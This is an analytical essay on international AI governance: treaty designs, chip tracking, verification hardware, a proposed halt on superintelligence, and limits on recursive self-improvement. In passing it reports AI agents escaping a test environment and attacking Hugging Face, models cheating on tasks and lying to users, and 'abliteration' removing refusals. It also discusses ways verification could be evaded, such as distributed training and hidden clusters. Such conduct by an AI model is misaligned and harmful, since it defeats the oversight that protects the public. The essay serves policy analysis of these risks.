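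Even good instruments miss activity at sites that inspectors do not visit. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites, and inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. An AI agency would have the same difficulty with undeclared data centres. The chip registry would help, since investigators could ask where missing chips had gone.

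The line between civil and military uses is much clearer for uranium than for AI. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons normally need about 90%, so an inspector can test a sample to tell which use it suits. No such measurement exists for AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or an army exploit them. The agency would have to examine what a model could do and who had access to it. It would also have to decide whether to enter military data centres, which governments would strongly resist.

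Nuclear thresholds hardly change. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and better mathematics will not greatly reduce that amount. But the compute needed for a given AI ability falls as developers find more efficient methods, so a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of the systems with that ability every year. An international AI agency would therefore need authority to revise its thresholds often.

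Governments built the first nuclear bombs and controlled the materials, but private companies build nearly all frontier AI. Companies that sell in many countries have a reason to support international rules, because they would rather follow one set than a dozen, but they also have reasons to fight inspection. In the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, and AI companies would have similar fears about their training methods.

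The nuclear model is a reasonable guide to controlling the supply of chips but a poor one for controlling finished AI models, which limits how much safety the agency could promise.

### What the hardware can and cannot do

Proposals for AI treaties often treat chips that count their own operations or switch themselves off as ready to install. Ansari (2026) examined 20 such mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rated how close each was to use. The table groups the main ones by what an agency would use them for.

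| Task | Available now | Nearly ready | Needs research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow chips | Customs and trade data | A chip registry; location checks by software | Location hardware that resists tampering |
| Check a training run | Site inspections; cloud companies' records; electricity use | Stronger identity checks on cloud customers | Reliable counting of operations on the chip; proof of how a developer trained a model |
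| Stop a violator | Export controls; suspension of cloud accounts | External limits on the size of clusters | Remote shutdown |

Ansari considers multiparty control even more remote. Several governments would have to approve a large run with their own cryptographic keys before it could start. Nobody has built a prototype, and designers would have to decide what happens when one government does not reply.

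A national regulator can mostly rely on existing technology because it can order a cloud company to hand over records and prosecute an executive who lies. A treaty agency dealing with suspicious governments needs evidence that does not depend on their honesty, and the technology for providing it is the least developed.

Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that record its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner can reach them through the chip's internal software. To satisfy a rival government, the counters would have to resist tampering by someone with the chip in a laboratory and plenty of time.

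Under proof of training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals and record which data it used between them. An inspector could then repeat a short stretch of training and check whether the result matched the saved copy. Researchers have described several versions, but none is yet both provably secure and practical for a frontier model. The inspector would also need access to some of the developer's most valuable secrets, perhaps on a computer that both sides trusted.

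Location checks are further along. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds must be within 750 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the answer to make a chip look farther away, but cannot make it look closer. Belfield writes that a chip diverted from Europe to China would answer a few microseconds late, but this greatly understates the delay. A distance of 8,000 kilometres adds at least 53 milliseconds to the round trip, which is easy to measure.

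The method can still fail, because a smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could have another device answer from the permitted country. Knowing where a chip is also does not show what it is computing. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment of the options by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that location signals backed by physical inspections would be affordable and would give investigators useful leads, but that this system has serious shortcomings its supporters have mostly neglected.

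Chip tracking is also the part of Belfield's plan closest to becoming law. A committee of the US House of Representatives passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and in November legislators were negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* by Rehman (2026), who has no legal training. Within a year of enactment, the government would have to require a security mechanism for exported advanced chips, and it could choose location signals, periodic inspections or another method. Rehman points out that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first.

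The industry's main trade association called a US bill's chip-tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who sponsors the bill says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this from an interview in MIT Technology Review, and Nvidia did not confirm it. The bill would serve American export controls and would not create an international registry, but it could produce a working tracking system that a later treaty could use.

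The more ambitious hardware will take much longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for the new chips to spread widely. Work that began in April 2026 would finish between late 2031 and the spring of 2034. Ansari thinks the few countries that now dominate chipmaking might lose their leverage as early as 2032 or as late as 2036. If Glenn is right that self-improving AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2031, an agency would have to begin with registries, electricity bills and on-site inspections.

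Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be unbreakable, as long as an attack leaves evidence, as a broken seal does at a nuclear site. A government with an excellent laboratory could alter a few chips, but it could hardly alter 300,000 unnoticed. A secret flaw introduced at the factory would be more worrying, because every chip from that production run would have it.

A developer could also evade the threshold by splitting a training run across many places. If it rented chips from a dozen cloud companies and stayed below the threshold at each, the companies would have to share their records to detect the run. Start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the method can match the largest data centres.

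### Delay, rivalry and unequal benefits

The history of the IAEA suggests that a similar system for AI would be slow to build. The atomic bombings of 1945 gave governments a clear reason to act, and AI has had no comparable event. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The IAEA opened in 1957, the NPT followed in 1968, and the standard agreement for full inspections dates from the early 1970s.

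Belfield accepts that the institutions he proposes could take years or decades to build, but argues that governments can build them in steps, each worthwhile on its own, and that chip export controls already exist. He also hopes that tests of dangerous abilities will persuade governments to act without a catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face has since given governments stronger evidence than any such test, but it did not change the American position.

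The feasibility study that the Council of Presidents' panel proposed could at least shorten the delay by settling the agency's design in advance.

A more serious objection to the allied partnership is that it could speed up the race it is meant to calm. Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. In his judgment, the allied project ranks first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. He argues that a project with a clear lead has time to be careful, and that America could hardly persuade a dozen allies to join a surprise attack without the plan leaking.

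China would probably see it differently. Chip exporters might sell their best products only to the partnership, and Belfield thinks including an adversary would carry an unacceptable risk of espionage. He also expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China. He says a rival that could not win would have to accept American dominance, reach an agreement, or threaten to use force.

Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, found that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve America's nuclear lead. They argue that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and each gained from stopping the further spread of nuclear weapons. Belfield's partnership has the same weakness as the Baruch Plan, because a rival would have to trust an arrangement that keeps it behind.

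The partnership's lead may also be too small to give it much time. Ansari cites evidence that Chinese models have matched leading American ones within months, and a study that found very strict export controls can backfire by pushing a rival to develop its own technology. Spies could shorten the lead further, as Soviet agents in the Manhattan Project shortened the American lead. If the partnership were only six months ahead, it would be under nearly the same pressure to hurry as the companies are now.

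Belfield expected bipartisan support to keep American export controls on chips in place for the foreseeable future, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Democrats were still pressing him over his dealings with China when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). An international agency cannot easily threaten to cut off a country's chip supply if the United States, the main exporter, wants to sell to that country.

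For these reasons the partnership looks like the weakest of the four institutions, and governments would do better to try the other three without it. They could then offer China access to better chips in return for inspections, which Belfield's chip agreement already allows in principle. China might refuse, since inspectors could learn a lot about its industry, but it would have something to gain. Experts in the Millennium Project's survey also disagreed about whether to concentrate the top chips in a few places.

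Poorer countries have a different complaint. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Many of them think they kept their promise but the nuclear powers did not. A chip agreement could repeat this, with a few rich countries deciding who was responsible enough to buy chips.

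In practice, the duties would be light for a country with no large data centres. The greater danger is permanent dependence on suppliers that could cut it off. Belfield's agency would also share the benefits of AI, but he discusses countries outside the partnership mostly in a footnote, where he writes that their bargaining power needs more research.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants at a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Belfield's agency could run such pools. The IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, kept for members that lose their normal supply, is a partial precedent. Stockpiled chips would be obsolete within a few years, so a guaranteed share of time on working machines would be more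 useful. Including that guarantee in the treaty from the start would give poorer countries a reason to join and something to lose if the system failed.

### Pooled research on the CERN model

Belfield's partnership would be very unlike CERN, although people often call a joint AI project a "CERN for AI". European countries founded CERN in 1954. Each member has one vote, and richer members pay more. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Soviet and American physicists worked there together during the Cold War.

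Belfield borrows cost-sharing from CERN, along with its practice of building one machine at a time and then deciding whether to pay for a bigger one. He rejects most of CERN's other features. A frontier model could be useful in war, so the partnership would guard its results and exclude rivals. He prefers to compare it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States keeps control, though he admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

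Cost is another difference from CERN, whose largest accelerator took roughly $5 billion to build. Belfield expected a frontier cluster in 2030 to cost hundreds of billions. Even rich countries would struggle to pay that together, so he wants the companies included in the project.

A laboratory for safety research could stay much closer to the original. Its scientists might work on tests that a model cannot recognise as tests, or on the tamper-resistant counters that a treaty would need, and publish their findings. Countries that distrust one another could take part, because a better way to detect a deceptive model helps all of them without giving any of them a weapon. Some results would still need careful handling, since developers can more easily train a model to pass a test that has been published.

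Such a laboratory would also need access to frontier models, which only the companies could provide. It would have no authority over those companies and could not stop a dangerous training run. But a few willing governments could start it before China and the United States agreed on inspections, with a budget much closer to CERN's than to a frontier cluster's.

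## An agreement to halt the development of superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wants governments to stop frontier training, which Belfield's agency would inspect but allow. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four of the institute's staff, sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt that could last decades.

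Scher and colleagues published the draft in November 2025, shortly after tens of thousands of people had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported building it. Scher and colleagues wanted to show what such a ban could look like in practice.

### How the halt would work

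The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for this ability, so the treaty would rely on limits they can measure. It would treat any unauthorised training above those limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer said the training was for.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
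| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
| Less than 10^22 operations | Unrestricted |

These limits are far below current practice. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10^25 operations, ten times the 10^24 at which the ban would begin. The 10^27 operations that the imaginary Brazilian company wanted to use would be a thousand times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 operations.

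Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to declared and monitored sites. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them, but inspectors would make them switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Sixteen H100s take about a week to do 10^22 operations and two years to do 10^24, so a small unmonitored cluster could not easily break the ban.

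The treaty would also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical.

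An Executive Council would run the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to each decision. A technical body under the council could tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Unlike the Millennium Project's licensing plan, the treaty would cover military data centres, although foreign inspectors might get less access to them than to other data centres.

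States outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members. If members had credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, they could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They could do the same to a member that cheated. A country could leave after giving twelve months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters.

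Members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression, but they cannot make that promise on behalf of a country that never joined. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and many governments would refuse to interpret it as covering a training run.

The draft does not specify the conditions for lifting the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring a research field with years of success at alignment, broad agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a development project that the whole world could monitor. Governments might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power. Since the council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in force even if the other thought these conditions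 had been met.

### The case for a halt, and the objections

The argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence built too soon could be catastrophic.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make it safe.
3. No party will stop alone.
4. Governments can verify a halt.

The evidence for a catastrophe is mostly expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, and a sceptic can add that all these numbers are guesses about a technology nobody has seen. Scher and colleagues reply that governments impose strict rules on nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times less likely, so even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. This is a good answer to someone who accepts the 10% figure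 and still wants to continue development, but it does little to persuade someone who thinks the risk is close to zero.

Other critics prefer to build defences, as societies have done against most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues think such defences would fail at least once, because some attacks, possibly including biological ones, are much cheaper than the defences against them.

The most serious safety objection to a long halt is that AI could do the alignment research itself, so a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that early AGIs would be both capable enough to solve the problem and trustworthy enough for people to rely on their solutions. A more capable system might find the answer, but would be more dangerous to build. They point out that current models still cheat on tasks and lie to users. The later attack on Hugging Face by AI agents is a much worse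 example. However, a halt would also deny safety researchers better AI tools, so it could delay a solution to the problem that justifies it. The draft agreement's exceptions for safety evaluations would help a little.

The claim that no party will stop alone rests partly on how little stopping alone would achieve. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years. Some companies say they are willing to slow down. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Anthropic wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a slowdown if models began building their own successors. But Anthropic meant a coordinated slowdown, which supports the claim more than it undermines it.

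Whether countries that will not stop alone would agree to stop together depends on what their leaders believe. If both governments think superintelligence would kill everyone, neither gains by cheating, and each mainly needs to know that the other has stopped. If either thinks the winner would dominate the world, it has a strong reason to cheat, and verification would have to be nearly perfect. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory, but a leader who disagreed would still act on it.

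They admit that "there does not yet exist the political will" for the agreement. They expect this to change as leaders come to understand the danger, and describe a gradual path towards a treaty. The United States and China might begin with a joint declaration and safety research, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The early steps would be useful even if no treaty followed. So far, even the attack on Hugging Face has not changed the American position.

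Ansari finds that the verification hardware most useful for a treaty is the least mature. This is less of a problem for a halt than for Belfield's agency, because inspectors could stay at declared sites and have unverifiable chips turned off. Hidden sites are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one of 1,000. At the speed they assume, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the banned level in about 12 days. In a year, the chips could do about 3 × 10^25 operations, roughly ten times what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. That is probably far too little for superintelligence with current methods, but better methods could change this.

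The draft also weakens its rules for surprise inspections by requiring the Executive Council to approve each inspection by consensus. A country must admit approved inspectors within 24 hours, but China and the United States could each block the approval of inspections on their own territory. They would therefore have to rely on spying and whistleblowers to check each other's secret sites.

### Algorithmic progress under a fixed cap

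A cap on operations also weakens as researchers find ways to get more ability out of each one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then looked at families of models that developers had trained in the same way at different sizes, to see how much capability compute alone could explain:

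capability = *k* × log(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* represents the quality of the methods. Among the leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year, and *k* averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

If a cap stays the same while efficiency improves sixfold a year, it allows 6^*t* times as much effective training after *t* years, or 216 times as much after three.

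| Years after the halt begins | What 10^24 operations would be worth with the original methods | Cap needed to stay equally strict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. If a halt began now and methods kept improving at this rate, a developer could comply with the cap and still match a 10^26 model in about two years and seven months. This would not be a disaster in itself, because the treaty would let people keep using today's models. But methods would continue to improve, and in the fourth year the same legal run would be equivalent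 to about 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

Kaplan's figure worried people who had put their hopes in monitoring compute. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that depend on such monitoring. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Kaplan was describing most of the year's models, so Anthropic's most capable ones may have used more.

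Regulators could keep lowering the cap, but after three years the ban would have to start below 10^22 operations, as the last column of the table shows. The draft requires no monitoring below that level, which sixteen H100s could reach in three and a half days. Inspectors would need to search universities and offices for small clusters and, eventually, homes for ordinary computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier paper by Scher and Lisa Thiergart, adds that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, so breaking the cap would also become cheaper.

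Algorithmic progress is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as training. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which gives a factor of 27 after three years instead of 216. They also worried about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A compute cap would give little warning of another such invention.

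The factor of 216 is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates for different model families range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, or anything from no change to a factor of 125,000 over three years. They also assumed that new methods help equally at every scale, but Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A developer limited to fewer than 10^24 operations might therefore gain less than calculated.

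A halt would also slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a simple model in which the rate of progress is proportional to research labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If a halt cut research compute by 99% but left researchers as productive as before, progress would fall to about an eighth of its former rate (0.01^0.45 ≈ 0.13). Sixfold yearly improvement would become about 25% a year, and the gain over three years would shrink from a factor of 216 to about two. Nobody has tested the formula on such a drastic cut, but it suggests that controlling the chips used for experiments, which are much easier to inspect than ideas, could achieve much of the effect of a research ban.

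Another possibility is to limit a measurement of the model itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree not to pass certain levels of pretraining loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It improves with better methods as well as with more compute, so the limit would not need lowering whenever someone found a more efficient method. However, Kaplan notes that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within the limit and still produce a much more capable agent.

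### A narrower limit on recursive self-improvement

Scher and colleagues' draft concentrates on preventing new training because, when they wrote it, running existing models did not seem likely to speed up AI research much. They warned that if AI could already do much of the research, governments would also have to control how people used existing models, which would be more invasive. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is close to that point or has already passed it.

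The Future of Life Institute wants governments to deal first with the danger of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself or builds its successors, with each version better at building the next. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Mark Brakel, the institute's policy director, endorsed a call by the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel also wanted countries to invest in verification hardware for a later agreement that includes China and the United States. The institute also signed AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which urged governments to negotiate a common threshold and an authority able to verify it. At present, companies set their own limits and decide whether they have kept to them.

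| | Full halt | Limit on recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| What developers could still do | Run existing models and train small ones | Train larger models, with people directing the research |
| What inspectors would check | Chips, training runs and researchers | How much of the research AI does, and how well people oversee it |
| An easy way to cheat | Hide a small cluster | Have staff approve AI decisions they do not understand |

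A narrower limit, on recursive self-improvement, would be easier to accept because companies could keep improving their products. Some of its support comes from inside the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". Kaplan wants to avoid it without human oversight. The institute accuses Anthropic of pursuing it anyway, and Anthony Aguirre wants the company to stop and to support laws that would also bind its competitors.

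It is hard to say exactly where the limit should be. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when AI capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason. The company told investors in November 2026 that it might reach this threshold imminently. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic had probably crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half after accounting for the growth in Anthropic's research compute.

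If careful readers cannot agree whether one unusually well-studied company has crossed its own threshold, rival governments would have little chance of agreeing about each other's companies. A treaty would need something easier to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. The last is probably the easiest to audit. Tadepalli's analysis also supports limiting research compute, which would slow both human and AI researchers.

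Even a well-enforced limit would not remove the danger that worries Scher and colleagues. Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate comes from models released by 2025, when people still did most AI research. At that pace, human researchers could eventually produce superintelligence without recursive self-improvement. The narrower limit would give governments more time to prepare, but unlike the halt, it would not require anyone to solve alignment before continuing.

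### Lost benefits and concentrated power

Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would forgo useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the American lead. If a safe superintelligence could halve the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, each year of delay would mean 30 million preventable deaths. A 10% chance that superintelligence kills all 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives. Counting only people alive today, a halt that removed the whole risk would therefore save lives on balance if it lasted less than about 27 years. If the risk were 1%, the halt would have to end within three years.

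These numbers are invented, and a superintelligence might save far fewer lives or take decades to do so. Counting future generations would also justify a much longer halt, since extinction would prevent them from living. But the example shows why people who agree that superintelligence is dangerous can still disagree about a decades-long halt. Continued work on medical AI would reduce the number of lives lost to the delay, although it might not discover everything that a more general system could.

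Critics also fear that the halt's enforcers would become too powerful. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing. They argue that the alternative is worse, because without a halt, one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is strong against an unregulated race but weaker against a limit on recursive self-improvement or national licensing, which would also restrain companies without giving two governments so much authority over everyone else.

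Under the draft, the United States and China would set the rules for every member, and either could veto a change. A member could attack a suspected data centre and have the council review the evidence afterwards, but either country could presumably block a finding against itself. Smaller countries would get access to chips and protection from a dangerous race, but no vote. The council could admit more members to make this fairer, but each new member would also get a veto, which would make it harder to respond to an emergency and to end the halt.

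## Agreements among smaller groups of states

The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would start with two governments, and others could join later. In 2026, governments made four agreements on AI without waiting for all UN members, but all four were much weaker than a halt.

| Agreement | Members | What they set up | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), July | 29 countries, including China and Russia | An organisation in Shanghai | A signed treaty |
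| Finland–Norway call, September | 20 countries and the European Commission | Nothing yet | None |
| US–China dialogue, September | The two governments | Talks, and a channel for reporting incidents | No known treaty; each government published a short summary |
| Paris call, November | Nine governments and nine companies | Nothing yet, though they promised a shared collection of test results | None |

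The United States takes part in only one of them, and none could stop a company from training a model.

### The Finland–Norway call

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full text of a statement that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September, two days before the Security Council met to discuss the safety of advanced AI. The leaders who signed it wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission. They made three requests:

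1. Companies should write transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before a model's release, and should give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

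"Mandatory" here describes a company's own protocol, so a company could require its staff to test every model and then change the rule a year later. Only a law would make testing mandatory in the usual sense, and the leaders did not promise to pass one. Testing before release would also have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI was still training and testing the agents when they escaped. Evaluators would have had to check the security of the test environment before the tests began.

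The third request matters most for AGI. Suppose governments set a threshold at AI that can do a month of AI research without human help. If a national institute found that a new model had crossed it, it would tell the institution, whose staff would call ministers together within days. The ministers might still disagree about what to do, but nobody would first have to persuade them to meet. Supporters of a special session on AGI have been trying since 2024 to persuade governments to hold one.

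Such an institution would need test results from companies, and "enable verification" could mean either sending its own inspectors or merely helping national ones. The leaders left these questions open. They asked UN members only to explore the idea, so a government could sign the call and later oppose every design for the institution.

Accounts put the number of countries at 20, 21 or 22, but the published names currently support 20, plus the European Commission. The text has 22 signatures, including two from Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed, and one from Ursula von der Leyen for the Commission. The figure of 22 countries therefore seems to be a count of signatures. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, gave 21 a day later, possibly by subtracting the Commission from 22 and overlooking the second Finnish signature. Another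 country may also have joined overnight, since the call remains open to new endorsements.

Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the EU's member states, and only eight of them signed. Stanciuc pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Three of those six countries joined the next agreement seven weeks later.

### The Paris call

France's President Macron wanted companies to make promises alongside governments. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as signatories on 9 November. The company signatories are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The list does not include Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

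Official lists differ here too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero. Canada noted that its list was still changing, which probably explains why the other list has three more governments, but not why it lacks Sakana AI.

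The copies of the text also differ by one word. In the Dutch copy and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The Canadian copy leaves out verification. This has little practical effect because the signatories did not create a way to verify anything.

They did promise to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. They also committed to sharing information about serious incidents, and saw value in classifying them in the same way. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and recognised that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage.

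The developers' most useful promise is to have mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training and internal use. This covers the stage at which OpenAI lost control of its agents. But the promise applies only to operations "within their control", which excludes copies of an open model that other people run. Those people can also remove the model's safeguards, for example by "abliteration", altering the model internally so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The developers only acknowledged that risk.

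The declaration is not legally binding. It has no deadlines, no penalties and no organisation to check that signatories keep their promises. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks enforcement power.

The firmest commitment is to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. In the EU, the AI Act binds developers whether or not they went to Paris. The commitment adds least in the United States, because the government's framework for seeing models before release is officially voluntary. New rules would matter most there, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have their headquarters in the country.

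Voluntary promises can still change what companies do. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish, by the next summit, policies for managing severe risks, and most of the leading developers did so. Outsiders could easily check whether a policy existed. The Paris repository could work the same way if the signatories set a date for it. Outsiders would find it much harder to check a shutdown mechanism inside a company. A company that makes a false public promise can also face legal trouble in the United States, where consumer law forbids deceiving customers.

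### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they did not hold a second round under the Biden administration. The Trump administration began with a narrower aim. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, and both sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. Later that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to an incident channel and a regular dialogue.

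*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while China called them an "AI Dialogue" and expected it "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI, so the name does not mean the dialogue is limited to machines far beyond human ability.

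The US and Chinese governments have not publicly defined what counts as an incident. Before the summit, the Americans wanted alerts about incidents that count as national security threats (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Bessent later described a direct way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a notification would contain (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

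It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the agreement named in its title, but Xinhua's account does not mention one.

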